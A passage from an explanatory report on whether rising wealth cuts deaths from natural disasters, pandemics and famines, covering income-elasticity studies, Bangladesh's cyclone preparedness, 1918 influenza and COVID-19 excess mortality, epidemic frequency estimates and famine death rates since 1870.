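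| What the model removes | Income elasticity | Fall in deaths when income doubles | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.21 | 14% | No |
| Changes that affect every country in the same year | −0.32 | 20% | Yes |
| Lasting differences between countries | −0.59 | 34% | Yes |
| Both | −0.11 | 7% | No |

If only the lasting differences between countries are removed, the estimated effect of income still includes everything else that improved over time, because incomes rose while forecasts and medicine got better. Also removing the changes over time that all countries shared narrows the question to whether countries that grew faster than the rest also cut their deaths faster. They did, slightly, but the difference could easily be chance.

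Mercer and Reed reasonably concluded that the link between income and disaster deaths is fragile, but that does not mean the effect is zero. The last estimate is compatible with a doubling of income cutting deaths by 28 per cent or raising them by 20 per cent. Their models also hold schooling constant, so any lives that growth saves by paying for schools count as an effect of schooling, not income. The models also remove changes common to all countries, which excludes any benefit of growth that crosses borders, such as a satellite that one country launches and fifty others use.

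Economic damage gave the opposite result. As a share of national income, it fell strongly as countries grew richer in nearly all of Toya and Skidmore's models. They suggest that foreign aid can make up for a lack of doctors but not for a lack of solid buildings. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because if national income doubles and a storm does the same damage, the share halves even though no one is better protected. The fall they estimate is larger than arithmetic alone would produce, but it rests on damage figures they considered unreliable.

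### Disasters missing from the data

These studies depend on databases that leave out disasters that did little harm. Suppose ten identical cyclones strike a rich country and ten strike a poor one. In the poor country, each kills 20 people. In the rich one, nine kill nobody and are left out of the database, and the tenth kills 20. The average recorded cyclone kills 20 people in both countries, so wealth appears to make no difference, although the poor country lost ten times as many people.

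Poor countries also undercount disaster deaths. If a government records half the deaths from a disaster in 1985 and all the deaths from an equally deadly one in 2005, the recorded toll doubles, and economic growth appears to have made disasters deadlier. This bias is especially a problem when comparing one country with itself over time. Unrecorded small disasters have the opposite effect, because leaving them out makes the average disaster in poor countries look deadlier than it was.

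Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. Mercer and Reed expected the missing disasters to hide some of the benefit of wealth, so they treated every toll of five or fewer as an unknown low number. They admitted this method was ad hoc, and it did not restore the income effect. Ward and Shively, in *Disaster Risk, Social Vulnerability, and Economic Development*, tried to control for influences on reporting in country records from 1980 to 2007. They found that low-income countries were still at greater risk from climate-related disasters and that higher income generally meant fewer deaths when one struck.

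A better remedy is to start from physical measurements of events. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021) uses a database built from seismographs, wind gauges, thermometers and rain gauges, which includes storms and earthquakes that did no harm. Tol could therefore examine whether an extreme event killed anyone and, if so, how many. Richer countries were less likely to report any deaths from storms, heat, floods and droughts, but more likely to report deaths from earthquakes.

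In Tol's analysis with country fixed effects, the link between income and the chance of any deaths disappeared. But where storms and floods did kill, the share of the population killed still fell sharply as a country's income rose. Tol does not list the calendar year as an explanatory variable, so this matches the result Mercer and Reed obtained before they removed worldwide trends.

### When more income brings more risk

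Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008) argued in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?* that rising income may increase disaster deaths in the poorest countries. A family that earns a little more may move to a crowded delta city for work, long before it or the city can afford good drainage. They found that flood risk rose with income up to $5,044 per person and fell above that. The turning point was $4,688 for windstorms and $3,360 for landslides. They found no such curve for earthquakes or extreme temperatures, where they think people's choices have less influence on exposure.

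*Floods have become less deadly*, an analysis of floods from 1975 to 2022, offers some support for the idea that wealth saves lives. The share of exposed people who died per flood fell in middle-income countries but rose in low-income ones. The comparison is slightly biased against the low-income group, though, because countries that grow leave it, and those that stay are often at war or badly governed.

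The turning points seem to contradict the journal version of the flood study, in which only poorer countries gained from growth. Exposure may explain part of the conflict. Ferreira held the number of people in the flooded area constant when estimating the direct effect of income, while Kellenberg and Mobarak explain the turning points by arguing that growth puts more people in such areas. If so, the death toll could rise even as vulnerability fell.

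### Governments, schools and radios

If income alone does not save lives, several things that come with it might. Tol examined state capacity, a government's ability to raise taxes and provide public goods such as dikes. He notes that the Netherlands began its dike programme soon after a new constitution, which he dates to 1849, created a strong central government accountable to a broad share of the people.

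In Tol's data, countries that collected more tax were less likely to lose anyone when a storm, flood, heatwave or earthquake struck, but when people did die, a larger share of the population died. Tol interprets this to mean that public protection prevents deaths in smaller disasters, so the ones that still kill are the worst. The results for state capacity no longer held when he compared each country only with itself over time. That is weak evidence either way, because the method relies on changes within a country, and tax systems hardly change over a few decades.

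Corruption is also hard to separate from poverty, as Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledged in their work on earthquakes. Cevik and Jalles (2023), in a paper also called *Corruption Kills*, compared each country with itself over time, from 1980 to 2020, and found that disaster deaths rose with corruption, while income had no clear effect. They wrote that the gap between the least and most corrupt countries implies a sixfold increase in deaths, but their coefficient implies an increase of about 13 per cent, or about 2 per cent for each point on a six-point scale.

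The evidence on democracy is mixed. Kahn found that democracies and countries with better institutions lose fewer people to natural disasters, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of natural disaster deaths with respect to income* (2010). *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* reports that democracy, good institutions and peace all lowered the predicted toll of floods between 2000 and 2018. Tol, using the standard disaster database, found that democracies lost more people, but this may be only because countries with a free press count more of their dead. The best-known argument that democracy saves lives concerns famine, which a government can usually see coming months ahead.

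Toya and Skidmore found that each extra year of schooling went with about 9 per cent fewer deaths, a stronger result than for income. In Mercer and Reed's strictest models, more schooling went with more deaths. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, point instead to Cuba, where nearly everyone can read a warning, schools teach children to prepare for hurricanes, and many people take part in civil defence.

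Cheap technology may be the strongest candidate, because it would explain why deaths fell even in countries that were not growing. Physics World reports that Bouwer and Jonkman studied 121 storm surges between 1900 and 2015 and found that surges killing more than 10,000 people became rarer, although far more people came to live on coasts. In 1900 many coasts had no sea defences and little or no forecasting. Both improved over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

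Fankhauser and McDermott, in *Understanding the adaptation deficit* (2015), suggest that wealth and institutions work together. As people grow richer, they want more safety and pay for it (a demand effect). Each unit of spending also buys more safety in a country with good roads and competent officials (an efficiency effect). Fankhauser and McDermott found evidence of both effects for cyclones and floods. If they are right, it makes little sense to credit only income or only institutions with saving lives.

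### Bangladesh

Bangladesh is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a country must grow rich before it can be safe. Its coast is low and crowded, and the Bay of Bengal narrows towards it, which makes storm surges from cyclones higher.

| Cyclone | Deaths | People who evacuated, in surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | almost 140,000 | 30.5% |
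| Sidr, 2007 | 4,234 | 41.4% |

*Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026) lists all three storms as category 4, the second-highest class, though other sources rate the first lower and the second higher. The death toll fell by 97 per cent between the 1991 and 2007 storms. If Ferreira's elasticity of −0.437 applied to cyclones, income would have had to grow about 3,000-fold to produce that fall. Income less than doubled, and the World Bank classed Bangladesh as low-income until 2015.

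The changes in Bangladesh were mostly organisational. After 1970 the government and the Red Crescent set up a Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers carry warnings from the weather service to villages by megaphone. The programme had more than 20,000 volunteers by the time Haque and colleagues wrote, and half are now women, according to Dialogue Earth's *How Bangladesh is beating the odds on climate disaster deaths*. The number of cyclone shelters rose from 44 in 1970 to 2,500 in 2018, and many of them are used as schools for the rest of the year. The country also built about 4,000 kilometres of embankments and replanted mangrove forest, which slows the storm surge.

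The early attempts show that a warning by itself does not save many people. In 1985 forecasters warned the coast of a severe cyclone in time, but shelters were far away and many people did not think the danger was serious. At least 11,000 died. When warnings went out in 1991, just over half the people Alam later interviewed remembered trusting them. Others stayed to guard their homes against thieves, or had nowhere to go, and flooding left only two shelters in five usable. By 2022, 94 per cent of Alam's interviewees said they trusted warnings, and the average distance to a shelter had fallen from 4 kilometres to about 1.

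None of this required the people on the coast to be well off. Alam interviewed 362 heads of household, all aged 59 or over, whose families had an average income of about $119 a month. With six or seven people in each family, that is roughly 60 US cents per person a day at market exchange rates.

The programme probably did not cause the whole 97 per cent fall. Evacuation rose only from 30.5 to 41.4 per cent between 1991 and 2007, which cut the share of people left in danger by about a sixth. Even allowing for the weakness of the surveys, most of the fall must have come from something else, such as embankments, sturdier buildings or where the storm struck. Sidr came ashore in the west, where mangroves absorbed some of the surge. Haque and colleagues believe that shelters, embankments and awareness programmes together saved millions of lives, but acknowledge there is no scientific evidence on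 the precise effect of each.

Luck has also helped since then. Our World in Data's *Bangladesh has become much more resilient to cyclones, saving many lives* notes that no year after 2007 has had more than 200 cyclone deaths, despite several category 4 and 5 cyclones. But a storm can reach that strength at sea and weaken before it reaches land. By Alam's count, Sidr is the only category 4 cyclone to have made landfall in Bangladesh since 1991. The four cyclones that struck between 2013 and 2017 were category 1 and killed 94 people in total.

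Myanmar, Bangladesh's equally poor neighbour, offers the closest comparison. Cyclone Nargis hit it in May 2008, less than six months after Sidr. International forecasters had given several days' notice, but the authorities passed on little of it, evacuated people late and had no known network of shelters. The storms differed, and Nargis struck a delta that seldom sees such cyclones, so its people had less experience of them. Still, Nargis killed about 138,000 people, more than thirty times Sidr's toll, and income can't explain that difference. Wealth also failed to make up for slow warnings in Germany, where flash floods killed at least 180 people in July 2021.

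Much of the wealth that helped Bangladesh save lives came from other countries. Its forecasters use data from American and Japanese satellites, and foreign donors helped pay for its shelters. A statistical model that compares Bangladesh's growth with its death toll would leave out this contribution.

Local income is starting to matter too. The share of Alam's interviewees who lived in brick or part-brick houses rose from 3 to 17 per cent, and one of the main reasons they gave for not using the public shelters was that someone nearby now had a solid building. Other reasons were overcrowding, a lack of privacy for women and fear of losing their animals. More money would help with most of these problems.

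## Do pandemics kill fewer people in richer societies, and are they becoming rarer?

Bangladesh cut its cyclone deaths with shelters, embankments and volunteers who gave warnings by megaphone. Unlike a cyclone, a pandemic can last for years and reach every country. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed somewhere between 20 and 100 million people, more than any storm, flood or earthquake on record. If wealth protects people from pandemics, that protection could save far more lives than sea walls and storm warnings do.

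### The influenza of 1918

Richer countries lost a much smaller share of their people in the 1918 influenza pandemic than poorer ones, even though doctors had no antibiotics, antiviral drugs or effective influenza vaccine. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Christopher Murray and his colleagues used good-quality death registers from 27 countries to compare death rates in the pandemic years with those in the years before and after. The pandemic killed 0.2 per cent of the population in Denmark and 7.8 per cent in central India, according to Minkel, in *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*. Income per head explained a large part of the variation.

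To estimate how many people a similar virus would have killed in 2004, Murray's team fitted a model that predicts a country's excess mortality from its income per head and distance from the equator. Applied to the world of 2004, the model predicted 62 million deaths (plausible range 51 to 81 million), 96 per cent of them in the developing world. If all these people had died in a single year, the number of deaths worldwide would have more than doubled. Developing countries had about four-fifths of the world's population, so the projection implies that a person there would have been roughly six times as likely to die as a person in a rich country.

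This is evidence for the vulnerability claim, but it has the same weakness as the simple comparisons of flood deaths, because rich countries in 1918 differed from India in many ways besides income. Few poor countries kept good registers at the time, so most of the deaths in the estimate are extrapolated. Medicine had little to offer in 1918, so the protection probably came from things like better food, less crowded homes and fewer other infections, but we can't tell from the registers how much each of these mattered.

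Murray considered 62 million deaths a plausible upper limit, but Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, thought it might be too low. The projection implied that the death rate in countries such as the United States would be a third of its 1918 level, and Ferguson doubted that high incomes would protect people that well. He added that HIV and malaria might have made people in poor countries more susceptible than they were in 1918. The limit also applies only to a virus about as deadly as the 1918 virus. By late November 2006, the H5N1 bird flu had killed 154 of the 258 people with confirmed infections, although it did not spread easily between people.

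### Counting the dead from COVID-19

COVID-19 was the first pandemic since 1918 deadly enough to test Murray's prediction, and for most of 2020 the official death counts seemed to contradict it. The United States, Britain and Italy reported some of the highest death rates in the world, while most African countries reported very few deaths. But official counts include a death only if someone tested the patient or a doctor recognised the disease, and many countries had few tests.

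The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore estimated excess mortality. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with a range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. That is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported. About 4.5 million of the excess deaths occurred in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021.

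They also compared COVID-19 with earlier pandemics as a share of world population.

| Pandemic | Excess deaths as a share of world population |
|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 1.0% |
| 1957 influenza | 0.04% |
| 1968 influenza | 0.03% |
| 2009 influenza | 0.005% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 0.06% |
| COVID-19, 2021 | 0.13% |

COVID-19 killed a larger share of the world's population than the 1968 flu pandemic did, even though the world was much richer by 2021 and had far better hospitals. The viruses differed and the population had aged, so growth may still have helped. The comparison shows that a pandemic's death toll depends heavily on the virus.

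More than half of the excess deaths were in lower-middle-income countries, which have about two-fifths of the world's people. India had an estimated 4.74 million (range 3.31 to 6.45 million), nearly a third of the total. The poorer half of the world therefore suffered more than official figures suggested, but its share of the deaths was far below the 96 per cent that Murray had projected for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

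The WHO also calculated P-scores, which give excess deaths as a percentage of the deaths expected without the pandemic. Peru's was 97 per cent, so nearly twice as many people died there as expected. Across the WHO's six regions, P-scores do not consistently fall as income rises.

| WHO region | P-score, 2020–2021 | Countries with monthly national death data |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 22% | 23 of 35 |
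| South-East Asia (includes India) | 22% | 2 of 11 |
| Europe | 17% | 51 of 53 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 12% | 9 of 21 |
| Africa | 8% | 6 of 47 |
| Western Pacific (includes China) | 0% | 9 of 27 |

Africa's score is low, but only 6 of its 47 countries had monthly data. For countries without any data, the WHO predicted deaths from other information, such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that came back positive, and the prevalence of diabetes. One of the predictors was whether the country had a high income, so the estimates for those countries already contain an assumption about how income affects mortality and are not independent evidence that it does.

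Other teams got different totals. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) estimated 18.2 million excess deaths over the same two years, and *The Economist* estimated 18 million. Wang's team, at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), often has higher estimates for individual countries than anyone else. Its estimates for Denmark are up to ten times as high as the other three sets compared in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026).

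The teams also disagree about whether the richer or the poorer half of the world lost more people. The IHME estimates that upper-middle and high-income countries, with 48 per cent of the world's people, had 53 per cent of the deaths up to September 2021. The WHO estimates that lower-middle-income countries alone had more than half of the deaths up to December 2021. The extra three months can hardly explain the difference.

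### Age, missing records and travel

If Germany and Iran, which both have about 83 million people, each suffered 100,000 excess deaths, their excess deaths per head would be equal. But Germans are much older on average, and about 2.5 times as many people die in Germany in a normal year. If Iran expected 400,000 deaths and Germany a million, Iran's P-score (excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths) would be 25 per cent and Germany's 10 per cent. Iran would look much worse by P-score, though neither measure is simply right.

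COVID-19 made this problem severe because it killed far more old people than young ones. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated the share of infected people who died in each of 177 countries up to September 2021. It ranged from about 0.5 per thousand in Singapore to 17 per thousand in Portugal. Differences in age explained about 47 per cent of the variation between countries, and income per head explained 3 per cent. The 3 per cent understates how much income both raises and lowers the death rate. Wealth helps people live to an age at which the virus, like heat, is dangerous, and it also pays for the hospitals that treat them.

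Missing records make poor countries look safer than they are. The WHO estimated that excess deaths were about equal to reported COVID-19 deaths in Tunisia, but 2.6 times as high in South Africa, 12 times as high in Egypt and more than 20 times as high in Algeria. Differences between these countries' official death rates therefore mostly reflect how completely they recorded deaths.

Researchers have tried to fill the gaps by counting graves on satellite images of Yemen and Somalia and collecting obituaries from Facebook in Syria. Gmanyami, Quentin and colleagues (2024), in *Excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in low-and lower-middle-income countries*, searched for all such studies and found only ten countries with complete enough figures to combine. India accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the excess deaths in their combined total. One entry, for a population the size of Jakarta's,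 lists 38,865 expected deaths and 1,881 observed ones. This would mean that the pandemic had cut deaths by 95 per cent, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

Wealth can expose more people to a virus. People in rich countries fly more, live in cities and mix with more strangers, so Covid-19 reached them early and spread fast. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) found that the first wave in 85 countries was more severe where the population was older and where the epidemic began earlier. Doctors in places hit early also had less time to learn how to treat the disease.

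One way around these problems is to use only countries with reliable records and adjust for age, as Madden did for 32 countries over 2020–2022. The rank correlation between income per head and age-adjusted excess mortality was −0.69. (At −1, the richer of any two countries would always have the lower death rate, and 0 would mean no link.) The relationship was steep among the poorer countries in the group and flat, or even slightly reversed, above an income of about $47,000 a head. New Zealand, in the middle of the income ranking, had fewer deaths than expected, while the United States, well above the middle, had considerably more. *Comparison of Vaccination and Booster Rates and Their Impact on Excess Mortality* found a similar pattern within Europe, where the correlation was −0.79 among countries with incomes below $40,000 but weaker and not statistically significant above that.

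These studies provide very little evidence about poor countries, because hardly any poor countries have weekly records of deaths by age. Bulgaria is among the poorest countries in Madden's sample. The countries with low incomes and high death rates were mostly former communist states, so their shared history may explain part of the link between income and deaths. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined studies of 79 countries and found 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 150 in upper-middle-income countries and 133 in lower-middle-income ones. The 79 included no low-income countries and only three in Africa.

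High-income countries lost roughly half as many people per head as middle-income countries, even though they had older populations and caught the virus earlier. This supports the vulnerability claim, though the gap was much smaller than in 1918. Nobody really knows the death rate in the poorest countries.

### Did preparation help?

In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19, researchers in the United States published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how ready they were for an epidemic, using categories such as prevention, detection, rapid response and the health system. The United States came first with 83.5, Britain second with 77.9 and Equatorial Guinea last with 16.2.

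In early 2020, countries with higher preparedness scores on the Global Health Security Index had more COVID-19 deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31, according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six analyses from March to October 2020 that all found a relationship in the same direction.

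Goldschmidt suspected that these studies had been done too early. He calculated the correlation between index scores and COVID-19 death rates at four dates in 20 European countries, which have similar age structures and fairly reliable data. In July 2020 the correlation was +0.52, so countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have higher death rates. At the end of 2020 there was no correlation. By July 2021 it was −0.55, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71, a strong link between higher scores and lower death rates, as the index's creators had expected.

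The sign changed because the virus reached some places late. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in the group in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Vietnam, which many people praised for keeping new cases mostly in single digits until April 2021, had more than 13,000 a day by September. Death rates compared partway through a pandemic therefore partly reflect which countries the virus has already reached.

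Correcting for missed deaths also reversed the apparent link between preparedness and mortality. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant. Each further 10 per cent on the preparedness index was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After correcting for deaths that governments had missed, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, 10 per cent fewer, though that last estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Well-prepared countries had seemed to do badly partly because they were better at counting deaths.

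In the European countries Goldschmidt studied, excess mortality correlated about as strongly with income per head (−0.71) as with index scores (−0.69). A country's score may therefore provide little information beyond how rich it is.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested this with 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker, and in most years it was indistinguishable from chance. This can happen if, for example, all rich countries score about 60 and have few excess deaths, while all poorer countries score about 45 and have many. A line fitted through all the countries would then slope steeply down even if a higher score made no difference within either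 group.

That is probably most of the explanation, but splitting the sample also made any real effect harder to detect, because each group has fewer countries and their scores are closer together. The sample also leans towards richer countries. Jang's team found that two of the index's six categories did predict lower mortality in 2021. These were the early detection of outbreaks and the "risk environment", which covers things like political stability. Advanced and emerging economies differed most on the risk environment. The health system category mattered less than the team expected.

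They also found that deaths from causes other than officially reported COVID-19 were about 10 per cent above normal in the typical emerging economy in 2020 and 2021, and close to normal in advanced ones. They attribute the excess mostly to disrupted health care. But these figures also include any COVID-19 deaths that went unreported, and the WHO's estimates suggest there were many.

### Trust

Bollyky's team compared 12 measures of preparedness, 7 of health care capacity and 10 of social and political conditions with countries' infection and death rates, after adjusting for factors such as age, altitude and the season. The preparedness measures did not meaningfully predict how many people caught the virus or what share of them died. Infection rates were lower in countries where more people said that most people can be trusted, where trust in government was higher, and where there was less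 corruption.

If the link between trust and infections is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13 per cent. A causal link is plausible because people who trust the authorities and their neighbours may be more willing to stay at home or get vaccinated. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easy to get, those with higher trust had higher vaccination rates. Within the United States, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower COVID-19 mortality in places with more social trust.

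But there are good reasons to doubt the 40 per cent figure. Trust is lower where incomes are more unequal and governments more corrupt, and the analysis could not separate the effects of the three. The infection rates are also modelled, using the IHME's death estimates. For Afghanistan, the model's central estimate is 988 infections per thousand people, with an upper limit above a thousand. Even after all the adjustments, about 60 per cent of the variation in infection rates between countries remained unexplained.

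Trust also tends to come with wealth but is distinct from it. Corruption was a similar factor in the earthquake studies, and Bangladesh's cyclone warnings started to work well once people believed them.

### Vaccines

The clearest gain from technical capability was the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December 2020, less than a year after China reported the outbreak. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, took about four years. Nothing comparable was possible in 1918, when nobody had identified the influenza virus.

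Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ by a factor of about eight. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated 19.8 million in the first year alone, or 14.4 million based only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

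Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson's team simulated epidemics in which nobody had a vaccine but people took the same precautions as they really did, so the virus spread much further. People would probably have been more careful if no vaccine had come, so 19.8 million may be too high. Ioannidis's team assumed that a smaller share of infected people would have died without a vaccine. If the higher estimate is right, vaccines prevented about two-thirds of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in their first year. Even the lower estimate is greater than the number of people killed by all the storms, floods and earthquakes of the past two decades.

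But more people died in 2021, when vaccines existed, than in 2020. Infections rose faster than vaccine supplies in many large countries that had mostly escaped the virus until then. In mid-2021 the Delta variant swept through India, and the WHO estimates that deaths in its South-East Asia region briefly reached more than twice the normal level. Rich countries had bought most of the early doses. Bollyky's team left poorer countries out of its analysis of vaccine coverage because so many of them could not get enough vaccine for trust to make a difference. In 2006 Murray had said that most vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics would not really reach the poorest countries.

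Income therefore protected people in two ways. Wealthy societies paid for the research that produced the vaccines, which eventually helped everyone, and they got the doses first. Jang's team found no substantial or consistent difference in excess mortality between advanced and emerging economies from 2022 onwards, but by then many of the people most at risk had already died, and many others had gained immunity through infection.

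### Are large epidemics becoming rarer?

The number of people pandemics kill over a century depends on how often they start and how deadly each one is. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, tried to measure both by listing every epidemic they could find in the historical literature. They found 395 between 1600 and 1945, and had death counts as well as dates for 182 of them.

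The study calculated each epidemic's intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people (the study's preferred figure) in roughly three years, when the world had fewer than 2 billion people, so its intensity was 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The study used this measure because it reflects how much an epidemic strains health services and the economy, whatever the size of the population.

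Like Cael with floods and storms, they then separated how often epidemics start from how severe they become. Plague, cholera, smallpox and influenza are very different diseases, but the intensities of all the epidemics fit a single curve across nearly three and a half centuries, so the researchers assumed that this curve has not changed. But the number of epidemics that started each year varied ninefold over the period. Roughly,

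yearly chance of an extreme epidemic = epidemics starting per year × chance that any one of them is that extreme

On the fitted curve, about one epidemic in 285 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. Using the number of epidemics that started between 2000 and 2019, the researchers estimated that such an event now happens once in about 880 years on average. In 1918, when epidemics started about five times as often, the average was once in 181 years. By this measure, very large epidemics have become rarer. The yearly probability of one has varied between 0.11 and 0.89 per cent since 1600, and today's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

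These figures come from *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published in March 2023, which replaced the original estimates of 400 years for today and 91 years for 1918. The correction lowers the estimated chance of another pandemic like 1918's within a century from about 22 per cent (once in 400 years) to about 11 per cent (once in 880 years).

The curve is a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. Doubling the intensity of an already severe epidemic lowers its probability by only about 39 per cent, and an epidemic ten times as intense is still about a fifth as likely. A few decades without a catastrophic epidemic are therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

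An epidemic with the intensity of the 1918 flu would kill about 47 million people a year today, because the world has more than four times as many people as it did then. This population growth almost offsets the fivefold fall in the frequency of such epidemics. If their severity has stayed the same, the expected number of deaths per year from them is about what it was in 1918, although the risk to each person is much lower.

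Severity has probably changed. The researchers wanted to exclude epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, but they often could not tell which ones those were, so they excluded everything after 1945 when they fitted the severity curve. Their estimate for today therefore combines the modern rate at which epidemics start with the severity of epidemics before antibiotics, intensive care and most vaccines. It describes how often a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918 would occur if people could do little about it. With modern medicine the true figure should be lower, but the data can't show by how much.

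Other omissions make the world look safer than it is. The researchers excluded epidemics that were still going on, including COVID-19, malaria and AIDS. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people since the 1980s, a period when the count shows fewer epidemics than in the past. Records from the seventeenth century are patchy, so some of the apparent changes over time may be changes in what people wrote down. The list covers only past outbreaks, so it can't show how much laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens might add to the risk.

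COVID-19 is estimated to be a once-in-129-years event, based on official reports of about 2.5 million deaths a year. The WHO's estimate of deaths is about three times as high, which on the same curve would make COVID-19 roughly a once-in-250-years event. Modelling suggested that without lockdowns and other precautions, some countries could have had up to eight times as many deaths. An epidemic of that intensity should occur about once in 523 years, which gives a person who lives to 100 a 17 per cent chance of experiencing one.

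### Why epidemics may start more often

Most new human diseases come from animals. As people clear forests, farm more land and keep more livestock, they come into contact with more animals and their viruses. Marani and colleagues cite research showing that new diseases emerged more and more often between 1940 and 2000. They think the rate of emergence could triple over a few decades, and calculate that an epidemic like the 1918 flu would then occur about once every 292 years instead of once every 880. The chance of one within a century would rise from 11 to 29 per cent.

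New diseases could be emerging more often while large epidemics become rarer if more viruses jump to humans but fewer spread widely, thanks to clean water, better medicine and quick isolation of the first patients. Better laboratories would also detect diseases that earlier doctors missed, which would exaggerate the rise in new diseases. If good public health explains why fewer outbreaks become epidemics, the rate of large epidemics depends on governments continuing to pay for it.

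In 2026 several rich countries were spending less on preparing for pandemics. The United States, which had been the WHO's largest funder, formally left the organisation in January. The remaining members had already approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO first proposed. In August 2025 the American health department began cancelling 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccine Britain used in 2020. The countries making these cuts still had the wealth and knowledge to look for the next pandemic, but had become less willing to do it. Early detection was one of only two parts of the preparedness index associated with fewer deaths in 2021.

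## Why did great famines become rare, and are they returning?

Famines have killed about 140 million people since 1870, more than four times Marani and colleagues' estimate of deaths from the 1918 influenza. Rising wealth, the usual explanation for the decline of famines, is largely the right one for Europe, Japan and much of Asia, where people became rich enough to survive a bad harvest. But the deadliest famine on record struck China between 1958 and 1962, while its government was trying to make the country rich as fast as it could. Nearly all the great famines since 1990 have struck countries at war.

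### The record since 1870

The fullest record is the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), which lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The foundation is a research institute at Tufts University, directed by the famine specialist Alex de Waal. The table shows total deaths from these famines divided by approximate world population, with each famine's toll spread evenly over its years.

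| Period | Famine deaths (millions) | Deaths a year per 100,000 people in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1870s | 16.5 | 120 |
| 1880s | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1890s | 10.2 | 65 |
| 1900s | 3.1 | 18 |
| 1910s | 7.9 | 44 |
| 1920s | 13.8 | 70 |
| 1930s | 16.3 | 75 |
| 1940s | 24.7 | 100 |
| 1950s and 1960s | 37.0 | 60 |
| 1970s | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1980s | 1.6 | 3 |
| 1990s | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2000s | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2010s | 1.1 | 1.5 |
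| 2020–2024 | 1.2 | 3 |

The average person in the 1940s was about twice as rich as in the 1870s, yet almost as likely to die in a famine. The famine death rate then fell by about 95 per cent in a generation, much faster than incomes rose.

Luck is a poor explanation for why no famine has killed 5 million people or more since 1962. The list has eight famines of that size, all of which began between 1876 and 1958. If they had kept striking at the same rate, the chance of none in the 62 years after 1962 would be about 1 in 200. The true chance is higher, because the eight came in clusters around the same droughts, wars and revolutions, but it is still low.

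The size of famines has fallen more than their number. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, about five great famines began per decade before 1950 and about four per decade since. Europe has had no great famine since the 1940s, while the share of years with one somewhere in Africa rose from a third before 1950 to nearly two-thirds afterwards.

### How wide are the estimates?

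Few famine-stricken countries keep good death records, so demographers estimate excess mortality by comparing censuses taken before and after the famine, or by asking a sample of households who has died and extrapolating to the whole population.

When a crisis lasts for years, small errors in the expected death rate can greatly change the estimate of excess deaths. Our World in Data (2017) describes two estimates for the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2001–2007. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 2.8 million excess deaths. The Human Security Report estimated 863,000, and its researchers thought the committee had assumed too low a normal death rate. The second estimate rises to 1.5 million if death rates would have kept falling without the war. The World Peace Foundation's list has only 290,000 for the whole of 1998–2007.

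That choice determines whether the 2000s were the best decade on record. With the committee's full estimate of 5.4 million deaths for 1998–2007, the rate for the 2000s would be about 7 per 100,000 instead of 0.8. That would be worse than the 1980s or 1990s, though still less than a tenth of the rate in the 1940s.

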